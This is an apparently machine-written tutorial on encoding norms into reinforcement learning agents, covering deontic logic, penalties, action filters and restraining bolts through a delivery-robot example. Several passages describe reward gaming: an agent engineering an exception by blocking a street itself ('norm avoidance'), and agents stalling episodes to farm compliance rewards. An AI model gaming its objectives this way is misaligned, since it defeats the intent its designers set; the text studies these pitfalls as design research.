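# Building moral norms into reinforcement learning agents

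## What norms are and where they can enter learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, must not do or may do, and the agent is able to break it. Traffic laws, table manners, the terms of a contract and much of what people call morality are norms. Engineers use reinforcement learning for agents that drive, trade and move goods around warehouses, and the people around these agents expect them to follow such rules.

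A reinforcement learning agent is guided only by its reward. If breaking a rule earns more reward, a competent agent will break it, so anyone who wants it to follow the rule has to change the learning task. Research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting agents under explicit norms, offers ways to write rules for a machine and to decide what happens when an agent breaks one.

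### A robot that learns from reward

Researchers model a learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Policies are ranked only by their expected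 return, so the best policy is the one with the highest.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for handing over a parcel and loses 1 for every step. The short route to the door takes 3 steps and crosses a private garden, while the long route follows the street and takes 7. A norm forbids the robot to cross the garden. Without discounting, the return is 10 − 3 = 7 for the short route and 10 − 7 = 3 for the long one, and neither figure takes the garden into account.

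The robot does not know these totals at the start and has to estimate them. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s: the return the agent can expect if it takes a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, revises the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the value implied by the latest step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference corrected in each update.

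If α and γ are 1 and every estimate starts at 0, the robot learns the value of the garden route in three trips. On the first trip, the last step, which brings a penalty of 1 and a reward of 10, gets the value 9. On the second, the step before it gets −1 + 9 = 8. On the third, the turn into the garden gets −1 + 8 = 7 and stays there. The street needs seven trips before its first step settles at 3, because the effect of the final reward moves back only one step per trip.

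The robot must also try actions that look unpromising, or it would never learn their value. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, the estimates in a table like this one provably converge to the true values. This guarantee is a problem in the garden example, because the better the algorithm works, the more reliably the robot learns to trespass.

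### Where the study of norms for machines came from

The first rules for artificial agents had little to do with ethics. They were meant to keep programs that share an environment from getting in each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) proposed social laws for this purpose in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*. Their journal paper, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), used mobile robots as its domain and concentrated on off-line design, in which the designers settle the laws before any robot runs. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, each gives up some moves, but all of them can get where they are going. The designers have to find a law that is strict enough to prevent collisions but loose enough for every robot to do its job.

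Tennenholtz (1998), in *Stable social laws*, pointed out that this approach assumed agents would follow whatever law the designer supplied, and that some laws look irrational when different designers build the agents. A reward learner raises the same problem even when one designer builds every agent, because it follows a law only to the extent that doing so increases its reward.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplied a vocabulary for rules that agents can break. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in 1951. It is useful here because it separates what is the case from what ought to be the case, so a system can record both that the robot is in the garden and that it should not be. Electronic institutions supplied a practical setting. These are online auction houses and markets where programs written by strangers bid and bargain,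 and where the platform accepts only the moves that the rules of the current stage allow.

The field that grew out of this work often goes by the abbreviation NorMAS. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe it as the study of how rules, norms and social expectations shape the behaviour of interacting agents. It covers how to represent and implement norms, manage violations, and get programs to reason with norms. They stress that the norms need not be moral or reflect human values. A bidding protocol counts as a norm in this field, and so does a convention about which side to drive on.

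Knoks and Slavkovik observe that researchers who borrow the methods for ethics typically start by stipulating that a set of norms is moral, then call behaviour moral to the extent that it complies. This provides a clear test, but the moral content comes ready-made from outside, and whether complying with stipulated norms makes an agent moral is a separate dispute. The garden norm is stipulated in this way. It could rest on property law, good manners or a duty to respect what belongs to others, and the robot would face the same learning problem in each case.

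### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and definitions

Norms that govern conduct are called regulative norms. In deontic logic, O(p) means "p is obligatory", F(p) means "p is forbidden" and P(p) means "p is permitted". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, lists the usual equivalences. F(p) is the same as O(not p), so a ban on entering the garden is a duty to stay out of it. P(p) holds exactly when O(not p) does not, so anything that no norm forbids is permitted.

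One can rewrite an obligation as a prohibition and vice versa, as *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) notes, but the two differ in a way that matters to a learner. The paper works with Markov games, which are MDPs with several agents, and treats prohibitions as bans that hold at all times and obligations as goals with a time limit. One of its prohibitions bars an agent from moving onto a square that has apples on it and lies in foreign territory. An obligation specifies what triggers it, what discharges it, and how much time is allowed, as in a duty to pay the cleaner within the next 30 steps. A single move shows that an agent has taken a forbidden square, but detecting a failure to pay the cleaner requires knowing when the duty began. The reward in an MDP depends only on the present step, so the designer has to add a clock to the state before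 the agent can learn about the deadline. Temporal-logic formulas, which describe sequences of events, offer a systematic way to do that.

Lawyers treat an explicit, or "strong", permission as an exception that overrides a ban when its condition holds. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Under the simple equivalences, which treat permission as only the absence of a ban, banning and permitting the same act is a contradiction. An agent cannot violate a permission, but a permission changes which acts violate other norms.

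The road example also needs two rules that do not command anything. One is that turning right counts as proceeding, and the other is that moving within, say, 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe. Such rules, called constitutive norms, have the form "in context Y, A counts as B" and define institutional facts in terms of plain ones. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Neufeld defines a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms and a priority relation that resolves conflicts between them.

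Constitutive norms are important for a learning agent because its raw state is often only a list of numbers. The robot's state records only that it is on square 14. Someone has to specify that square 14 is behind the hedge, that being behind the hedge counts as being in the garden, and that being in the garden without permission counts as trespass. A labelled MDP provides the first of these by labelling each state with the plain facts that are true there.

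A reward-seeking agent can also exploit exceptions. Suppose that the robot may cross the garden whenever an obstacle blocks the street, and that it can drag a bin across the pavement in one step, which lowers its reward by 1. It then collects 7 − 1 = 6 instead of 3 without breaking any norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. He doubts that designers can solve the problem by writing norms more carefully, given how often conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed in the history of computing. The bin example suggests he is right, because the exception for a blocked street is sensible, and its author would have had to foresee that the robot could block the street itself.

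### Making violations impossible or making them expensive

A usable norm must specify more than whether something is obligatory (O) or forbidden (F). *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) gives a norm an addressee, the states it regulates, conditions under which it starts and stops applying, rewards for keeping it and punishments for breaking it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) uses four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. Its sample norm forbids cars on a certain road from exceeding 15 km/h at any time and sets a €10,000 fine for violations.

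The same paper sets out two ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible by blocking every course of events that contains one. Sanctioning leaves violations possible but attaches a penalty, such as a fine. For the robot, regimentation is a locked gate and a sanction is a bill from the garden's owner. The gate keeps the robot out however much time it would save by crossing the garden, while the bill deters it only if the amount exceeds what the robot gains by trespassing. Since a norm in the sense used here is a rule that the agent is able to break, full regimentation is a limiting case in which the rule still exists but the agent can no longer break it. Social laws and electronic institutions use full or nearly full regimentation.

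In return, sanctions leave room to adjust. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine that the road is 10 km long and that the system aims for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At 15 km/h the journey takes 40 minutes, so the system misses its aim if every driver obeys the limit. The operator can relax the norm, for instance by raising the limit to 20 km/h or by applying it only in heavy traffic. With sanctions, but not with regimentation, the operator can also keep the norm and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5 so that more drivers break it.

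The €5 fine also shows a problem with sanctions. A prohibition with an affordable fine is hard to distinguish from an entry fee, and an agent that maximises a sum will treat it as one. Alcaraz makes this criticism of an earlier framework of his, which converted ethical judgements into numbers and added them to the task reward. He accepts such balancing in ethical decisions, where compromise is normal, but rejects it for norms, where compliance is an obligation and not a preference to trade against others. Not everyone will accept this distinction, since many moral duties are no more negotiable than traffic law. The worry still applies to any norm that the agent encounters only as a penalty.

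### Four places for the norm to act

The unmodified robot compares 7 with 3. A designer can interfere with that comparison at four points.

The most obvious place for a norm to enter learning is the reward. If the robot gets a norm penalty of 5 for crossing the garden, the short way returns 7 − 5 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by taking the long way along the street. The learning algorithm doesn't change. Neufeld notes that the designer must still decide when to punish and how severely. The designer can get either decision wrong. If roadworks lengthen the long way from 7 steps to 9, its return drops to 1, and the robot goes back to crossing the garden despite the penalty.

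A designer can instead leave the reward alone and change the optimisation problem, which defines what counts as the best policy. The robot now keeps a separate tally of violations and looks for the highest return among policies whose tally is zero. The short way scores 7 with one violation and the long way scores 3 with none, so the robot takes the long way, whether or not there are roadworks. Alcaraz adopts and extends an architecture of Neufeld's in which the agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and another for expected violations. At each step, the agent discards the actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold and picks the most rewarding of the rest.

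Norms can also enter through the set of available actions. A component between the agent and the world, here called an action filter, removes "enter the garden" before the robot chooses from the remaining actions. This is regimentation, built into the agent instead of the garden gate. A robot that learns from penalties has to cross the garden at least once to discover the penalty of 5, and its random exploration will take it there again. With a filter, it never crosses, even in training. The filter needs a way to determine which actions comply and a plan for states in which none do. The normative supervisor, a module that Neufeld and co-workers introduced in 2021, uses a theorem prover to identify compliant actions. If there are none, it scores each action by how much of the normative system it would violate and recommends the one that violates the least.

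Finally, the norm can act through other agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing agents built on language models and given norms in plain language in their instructions. Each agent can report another's actions. A report may lead to an agent's removal, after which it earns zero for the rest of the run. Suppose that neighbours watch the garden and that, with probability q, a report takes the robot out of service after its second step, leaving it with a return of −2 and nothing delivered. The expected return of the short way becomes 7(1 − q) − 2q, or 7 − 9q, which falls below 3 once q exceeds 4/9. The robot's reward function, algorithm and actions are unchanged, but the norm's effect now depends on how closely the neighbours watch.

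With both routes open, all four methods can send the robot down the street. They differ when the street is closed and the only alternative to the garden is to give up at once, for a return of 0. The robot with the penalty crosses the garden, because its return is then 2. The robot with a limit of zero violations gives up, and so does the robot with the filter, unless someone has written an exception for closed streets. The robot under observation crosses if q is below 7/9. The right behaviour depends on what is in the parcel and whose garden it is, but the choice of mechanism decides in advance what the robot does.

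### What researchers had used by the start of 2024

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed attempts to produce ethical behaviour with reinforcement learning. They searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024, found 605 results and kept the relevant ones. (The paper gives the number kept as 62 in one place and 48 in another.) They then sorted the papers by which component of the learner each one modified.

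To build in ethics, 22 of the 35 papers in this table, a little under two thirds, modified the reward function. Eight modified the policy, typically through inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Three modified the value function, two the objective function, and four something else, including one that changed the action space. These counts add up to more than 35 because a few papers appear under two headings.

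Another table in the review sorts papers by type of reinforcement learning. It lists 13 under multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each objective, and only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, where ethics limits what the agent may do. The reviewers also found several uses of multi-agent learning but did not count them as a category. The only family of test problems they found in significant use was about sharing resources fairly within a group.

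These numbers probably understate the methods that came out of research on norms. The search paired "reinforcement learning" with phrases such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment". It did not include "norm", "normative system" or "shield", the usual name for an action filter in safe reinforcement learning. It would have missed a paper that blocked forbidden actions but never mentioned ethics. The count is also nearly three years old, so it excludes the later work with language-model agents that report one another.

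Six of the papers Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed used abstract settings with forbidden or preferred states, often a grid with areas the agent must not enter. The reviewers found it hard to see many of these as being about ethics in particular, rather than safety or constraints in general. The delivery robot example is open to the same criticism, since replacing the garden with wet cement would change none of the numbers. The reviewers advised researchers to treat it as established that constrained and multi-objective methods can produce much of the behaviour people want, and to work on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints.

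## Turning a written norm into a penalty

The delivery robot earns 7 by crossing the garden and 3 by keeping to the street, so a large enough penalty for crossing will change its route. The penalty is harder to specify when the rule has a condition, an exception or a deadline. Early work on ethical reward learners mostly set by hand when to penalize the agent and by how much.

### Moral rewards written by hand

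*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) argues that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical learner. It objects that rule-based systems cannot reason about anything their designers left out. The paper treats the task as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives clues about the state instead of the state itself. It assumes there is one true ethical utility function and makes it part of the hidden state, so the agent learns about ethics in the same way as it learns about the rest of the world.

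One of their two test problems, Cake or Death, comes from earlier work by Armstrong. If the hidden state is "cake", baking a cake earns 1. If it is "death", killing earns 3. Every other combination earns 0. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on these numbers. If it thinks the two states are equally likely and has to act at once, killing has an expected reward of 1.5 and baking 0.5, so it kills. A penalty of more than 2 for killing in the "cake" state would have reversed the choice. The problem is a toy, meant to show how an agent can act well while it is still unsure what is right, but the framework has no method for setting the penalty.

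Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued against writing moral rewards by hand because listing every morally relevant situation is too much work and what is right can change with the circumstances. They proposed deriving the moral content from recordings of people instead. The people need not be doing the agent's task, because Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal.

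The ethics shaping method compares how likely the agent is to take each action in a given state with how likely people are to take it. The agent receives a penalty if it is more likely than people to do something they almost never do, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to do something they nearly always do. Otherwise the reward is unchanged. The size of the penalty or bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by one constant for penalties and another for bonuses.

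In one experiment, a robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. It received 20 points for reaching the milk and lost 1 for every other move. The robot hurt quiet babies by running over them and comforted crying ones by visiting them, but neither affected the task reward. The shortest route took 18 steps, and 48,620 routes tied for that length. With ethics shaping, the robot ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without shaping, and it learned the task about as fast. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did.

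Wu and Lin simulated the people, however, using a random walk that obeyed two rules about babies 95% of the time. They had therefore still written the norm by hand, but in the data generator instead of the reward function. With real recordings, the robot would earn a bonus for cutting through the garden if nearly every courier did so. Wu and Lin also had to choose the two constants, and they reported the best results over different settings. Ethics shaping can therefore determine when to punish, provided that common behaviour is good, but the size of the penalty still has to be tuned.

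### Why a harmless reward term cannot enforce a norm

Adding rewards to a task is an old technique known as reward shaping, and its usual purpose is to speed up learning. A robot that is paid only on delivery may wander for a long time before it delivers anything, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. The danger is that the agent starts to collect the small rewards and neglects the job. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are free of this danger. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add

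F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Policies that were optimal before remain optimal afterwards. When γ is 1, for example, the robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so over an episode everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the last state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(start), whichever route the robot took. All returns shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

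A designer might try to protect the garden with such a term by giving garden squares a potential of −5 and all other squares 0. The robot then loses 5 when it steps into the garden, as it would under a penalty, and loses nothing more while moving about inside. When it steps out, it gains 0 − (−5) = 5, which cancels the loss, so the short route still has a return of 7.

The same problem arises for any norm that conflicts with the task reward, because the norm is meant to change which policy is optimal and a potential-based term never does. Such a term also cannot break ties between optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which extends the result of Ng and colleagues, describes potential shaping as preserving the whole set of optimal policies. All 48,620 shortest routes to the milk would therefore stay optimal, whatever potential the designer gave to the squares with babies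 on them.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added term that is not potential-based may make the learned policy suboptimal for the original task, unless one knows more about the MDP. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such terms. An effective norm penalty has to be a term of this kind, so the designer has to check its side effects case by case. Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn the best policy under an existing penalty sooner.

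### The restraining bolt

A more systematic method starts from the written rule. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) presents the restraining bolt, named after the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to droids to limit what they do. The bolt and the agent may come from different parties and observe different features of the world. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and can detect where the items and people are. The bolt also has data on each guest's identity, age and what they have had. Its rules require that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack and that no minor gets alcohol. The bolt sends the robot extra rewards and a short code that tracks progress on each rule.

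Suppose the delivery robot is banned from entering the garden but, if it does enter, must close the gate before it hands over the parcel. The second rule is hard to express as an ordinary reward because the robot's state is only the number of its square, which is the same at the door whether the gate is open or shut.

The first step is to turn the task into a labelled MDP, with labels such as "in the garden" or "at the door". Norms often concern acts as well as places, so *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) lets the rules refer to the agent's actions too. Each episode then produces a trace, a list of what was true at each step. The trace of a quick trespass might be "enter", then nothing of note, then "deliver".

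Next, the designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic over finite traces, usually shortened to LTLf. This is ordinary propositional logic with operators for time:

- □p: p is true at every step from now on.
- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.
- p R q ("p releases q"): q stays true up to and including the step at which p becomes true, or to the end if p never does.

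The gate rule becomes □(enter → (close R ¬deliver)), where ¬ means "not". Whenever the robot enters, it must not deliver until it has closed the gate.

Software can turn any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Three states are enough for the gate rule: clear, pending and broken. The automaton starts in clear and moves to pending when the robot enters the garden. It returns to clear if the robot closes the gate, but if the robot delivers with the gate still open, it moves to broken and stays there. The formula is true of the trace so far exactly when the automaton is in a state marked as final, which for the gate rule means clear or pending.

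The bolt now adds the automaton's state to the robot's own. Instead of "at the door", the robot's state is "at the door, clear" or "at the door, pending", and it can learn to hand over the parcel in the first and go back to the gate in the second. With several rules the learner needs a combination of automaton states, written q₁ to qₙ, alongside its own state s. The reward is the task reward plus the payment rᵢ for each formula whose automaton is in a final state after the step:

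R′(q₁, …, qₙ, s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ

The new task is an ordinary MDP because its state includes everything that matters about the past. Q-learning therefore works without modification, and the best policy for the new task is also the best for the original task with its history-dependent rewards.

Adding memory for each rule multiplies the number of states. Ten rules with three automaton states each could multiply it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. In the worst case, the size of an automaton also grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. In a follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) argue that the automata for most norms stay manageable, because their size depends on how many temporal operators a formula contains and how deeply they are nested. Many combinations of states also never occur.

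De Giacomo and colleagues tested their bolt on the video game Breakout, where a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks out bricks. The bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent could see only the paddle and the ball, not the bricks, but still learned to follow the order. The same bolt worked on an agent that could only move the paddle and on one that could also shoot, although the two agents needed different policies. The researchers chose the time limits so that every run would find a policy that obeyed the rule, so the tests show that agents can learn such rules but don't measure how often they fail.

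According to their main theorem, an agent can learn the best policy from its own features and the automaton states, without seeing the features that the bolt uses. The proof drops the hidden features because the automaton's next state depends only on its present state and the next labels. This step seems insufficiently justified, because the next labels may themselves depend on the hidden features. If the party guests keep changing places, for example, a robot that knows only where people are standing cannot tell which of them is a minor, so training cannot teach it whom to refuse a beer.

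De Giacomo and colleagues say only that setting the size of the bolt's rewards and penalties requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards. They leave the choice of scale outside the paper's scope. Given a rule in the right form, the bolt specifies precisely when to reward or penalize the agent.

### Describing the violation instead of the duty

Temporal logic is an awkward language for norms because it has no operator for "ought". The formula □¬enter describes episodes in which the robot never enters the garden. If the robot enters, the formula is false, but the obligation to stay out is still in force, which is why entering counts as a violation. Neufeld and colleagues, following earlier work in legal informatics, conclude that no LTLf formula faithfully expresses an obligation. A formula can only describe the episodes that comply with a norm or those that violate it.

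Normative restraining bolts use an idea that the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958. Anderson reduced the logic of obligation to the logic of necessity by defining p as obligatory if failing to do p necessarily brings a sanction. To build a bolt, the designer writes a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent has broken the norm, and attaches a negative reward to it. The formula by itself only describes events, and the penalty makes it work as a norm. Sanctions in Anderson's logic have no size, but the size of the penalty matters here because the agent weighs it against everything else it could earn.

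The violation specification is the negation of the compliance formula, so it can be derived mechanically. For the gate rule, only the final states of the automaton change. Clear and pending are no longer final, and broken becomes final. The robot receives the penalty when the automaton reaches broken.

Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obligation by how they relate to time, and treat permissions as exceptions. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the norm, α is the required act or state, and δ is the deadline. In the last row, α is instead an act that a general norm bans.

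| Norm | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation: α whenever β | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | Lights on whenever it is dark |
| Maintenance obligation: after β, keep α true until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Lid shut from loading until delivery |
| Achievement obligation: after β, make α true at least once before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After entering, close the gate before delivery |
| Permission: α is allowed when β₁ and β₂, although banned when β₁ | ◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), with a positive reward | Entering allowed if the street is blocked |

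The ban on the garden, written as a punctual obligation not to enter, becomes ◇enter. The maintenance and achievement formulas look alike, but the robot breaks a maintenance obligation if the lid opens before the deadline arrives, and an achievement obligation if the deadline arrives before it has closed the gate. If the deadline never arrives, the achievement formula never becomes true, so a robot that leaves the gate open and never delivers the parcel has not broken the gate rule. The designer has to rely on the task reward to make it deliver.

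Neufeld and colleagues tested the formulas in a small game in which a travelling merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market and may meet bandits in dangerous areas. In one test, the merchant had an achievement obligation to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50 for being late. It learned to take a shorter, less profitable route that got it there in time.

### Exceptions and duties that follow a violation

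A permission is written as a reward that cancels a penalty. If entering the garden carries a penalty of 5, the designer adds a second formula, ◇(enter ∧ blocked), with a reward of 5. If the robot enters while the street is blocked, both formulas become true at the same step and the sum is 0. The robot cannot collect the reward without the penalty, because the second formula includes the condition that triggers the penalty. In the merchant game, extracting wood carried a penalty of 100, which an exception cancelled if the merchant had no wood yet, and the trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

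The bolt adds up all rewards and penalties, so overlapping exceptions can more than cancel a penalty. Suppose the robot is penalized 5 for entering the garden, but may enter when the street is blocked and also when the owner has invited it in. If the designer writes two exceptions with a reward of 5 each, the robot gets a net reward of 5 for walking through the garden on a day when both apply. The designer has to merge the two into a single formula with "or". Even then, the robot can still get the exception's reward by blocking the street itself with a bin.

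The gate rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when the agent has broken another norm. If the designer combines it with the ban on entering the garden in a single formula, the gate rule has no effect. An episode in which the robot stays out of the garden satisfies both parts. Once the robot has gone in, the whole formula is false whether or not the robot closes the gate, so it has no reason to do so. The restraining bolt avoids this by giving each norm its own formula and its own reward.

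Suppose the penalty is 5 for entering and another 3 for leaving the gate open, and going back to close the gate takes one step, which lowers the return by 1. The street is closed to the robot, and the norm against entering has no exception for that, so the robot can either cross or give up for a return of 0. Crossing returns 7 − 5 − 3 = −1 if it leaves the gate open and 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 if it closes the gate, so it breaks the first norm and keeps the second. If the street were open, the robot would break neither, because taking the street returns 3. The penalty for leaving the gate open has to be more than 1, the return lost by closing it. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot would leave the gate open for a return of 1.5.

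Neufeld and colleagues ran a similar test with norms they called "pacifist". The merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for violations, and had to give up its goods if attacked in one, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. They set up the game so that the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second, although the route through that area offered more resources.

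### Resetting the automaton after a violation

The merchant avoided the second dangerous area only because the automata had also been changed to reset after reaching their final state. A formula of the form ◇p stays true once p has happened, so without a reset its automaton stays in the final state until the episode ends, and the agent receives the penalty again at every step. This is unfair to an agent that has stopped offending, and it removes the reason to behave better. Neufeld and colleagues note that without a reset the merchant would have walked into the second area, since it was going to be punished either way.

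In their solution, the automaton's state after a violation depends on the kind of norm. After a violation of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so if the lid is open for three steps, the robot receives three penalties. Returning to the initial state would be wrong here, because the automaton would no longer record that the robot had loaded a parcel and that the lid still had to stay shut. The 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues includes these transitions in the definition of the enlarged MDP.

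Because of the reset, an agent that misses the deadline of an achievement obligation receives one penalty, and the duty ends. A robot that makes its delivery with the gate open receives a penalty of 3 and then has no reason to close the gate on the way home. Many human duties, such as paying a tax bill, continue after the deadline. To make the agent's duty continue too, the designer has to write another contrary-to-duty obligation, triggered by the missed deadline.

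### Why paying for compliance fails

The original restraining bolt rewards an agent for satisfying its formulas. When norms are conditional, rewarding good behaviour can fail badly, even though it may seem mathematically equivalent to punishing bad behaviour.

Suppose the robot receives 2 for every step it spends off the garden and still loses 1 per step. If two of the three steps on the short route are in the garden, that route returns 7 + 2 = 9 and the street returns 3 + 14 = 17, so the reward keeps the robot out of the garden. But standing still on the pavement also brings a net gain of 1 per step. If an episode can last 100 steps, the best policy is to wait for 93 steps and then take the street, for a return of 110. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for ever returns 100 and delivering at once returns about 16, so the best policy never delivers the parcel.

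The fault arises because a compliance formula such as □¬enter is true of every trace in which the robot has not yet entered the garden, including one in which it has done nothing. The automaton is therefore in a final state from the start, and the bolt gives a reward at each step. Conditional norms have the same weakness, because an agent complies with them for as long as nothing triggers them. Neufeld and colleagues found in their experiments that agents rewarded in this way prolonged their episodes and got stuck in cycles.

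A smaller payment would solve the problem for the delivery robot. If the robot gets p per step, waiting is unprofitable when p < 1, and the street is better than the garden when 3 + 7p > 7 + p, which requires p > 2/3, so a payment of 0.8 would work. In other tasks no payment works, as Neufeld and colleagues show with a small version of the merchant game.

The merchant earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market, but a norm forbids it to take wood. It also receives r for every step at which the compliance formula is true. Starting from a dangerous area, it can obey the norm and sell only ore, take the wood and forgo r once, or stay where it is and keep trying to escape from the bandits. These attempts never succeed, and the game ends after 15 of them with a loss of 50.

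Obeying beats taking the wood only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. The wood is worth 50 when the merchant extracts it and another 100 six steps later at the market, so the lost payment has to be larger than both together. Obeying beats staying with the bandits only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

because staying brings five more payments than finishing the job does. With γ = 0.9, a typical value, r has to be above 103.14 and below 59.99. Any payment large enough to save the trees is also large enough to make the merchant abandon its work.

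A different γ could open a gap between the two limits. With γ = 0.5, any r between 51.6 and about 6,650 would work. But a sale ten steps away would then count for less than a thousandth of its price, so the merchant would have little reason to go to market. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the task's designers may already have tuned γ for the agent's main job.

Giving the reward once, at the end of the episode, avoids the delay. De Giacomo and colleagues include a marker for the end of the episode that allows this, and in their experiments an episode stops as soon as the agent satisfies the formula. Their rules also describe tasks to complete, such as clearing all the bricks in order, so an idle agent doesn't satisfy them. For the delivery robot, a single bonus of more than 4 for an episode without trespass would make the street the better route. But the robot would lose the whole bonus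 the first time it entered the garden, so later visits would carry no further penalty.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) also gives a single reward for compliance. It describes a social setting as an institution, which consists of roles, actions, objects and norms. In its store example, a buyer must pick up the goods and then pay at the till. A separate mapping, the grounding, links these abstract terms to a particular robot and battery. At each moment a norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral, meaning not yet either. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it has fulfilled every norm, and the episode ends. Each step subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

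With the third status, a conditional norm that was never triggered need not count as a success. Because the only reward comes at the end, the robot gets no guidance along the way. In a store with 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded. Tomic and colleagues got better results when they cut the robot's input from 162 numbers to 39 by describing in detail only the objects named in the norms.

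Another experiment gave the robot a share of the reward as it fulfilled each norm. A robot could then break one norm and keep collecting rewards for the others, so the experiment stopped all these rewards after a violation or restarted the episode. Learning improved with these safeguards, even with an extra norm about leaving through the door.

Unlike the restraining bolt, this approach allows a policy learned in one setting to be reused in another. Tomic and colleagues mapped the same store norms onto a factory, where "buyer" became a forklift robot, "get the goods" became lifting a box and "pay" became leaving it at a hatch. The policy learned in the store worked in most episodes in the factory, while training from scratch there achieved little in 4 million steps. But in these experiments, following the norms is the whole task. The robot has no other reward to gain by stealing the battery,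 apart from the few ten-thousandths it would save by taking fewer steps, so the experiments do not show what it would do if breaking a norm earned more reward than following it.

### Working out the penalty for the garden

A normative restraining bolt gives the robot no reward for standing still, because no violation formula becomes true while it waits. The robot loses 1 at every step, as it did without the norm. If the penalty for entering the garden is x, the short route returns 7 − x and the street returns 3, so the street is better once x exceeds 4. At exactly 4, the routes tie and the robot may take either.

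The penalty needed depends on how the designer words the violation. The formula ◇enter penalizes the robot once per visit. If the formula is ◇garden, where garden is true whenever the robot stands on a garden square, the reset makes each step there a new violation. The short route has two such steps and returns 7 − 2x, so any x above 2 is enough. The second wording also penalizes a robot more for lingering in the garden than for hurrying through, which may or may not be what the owner wants.

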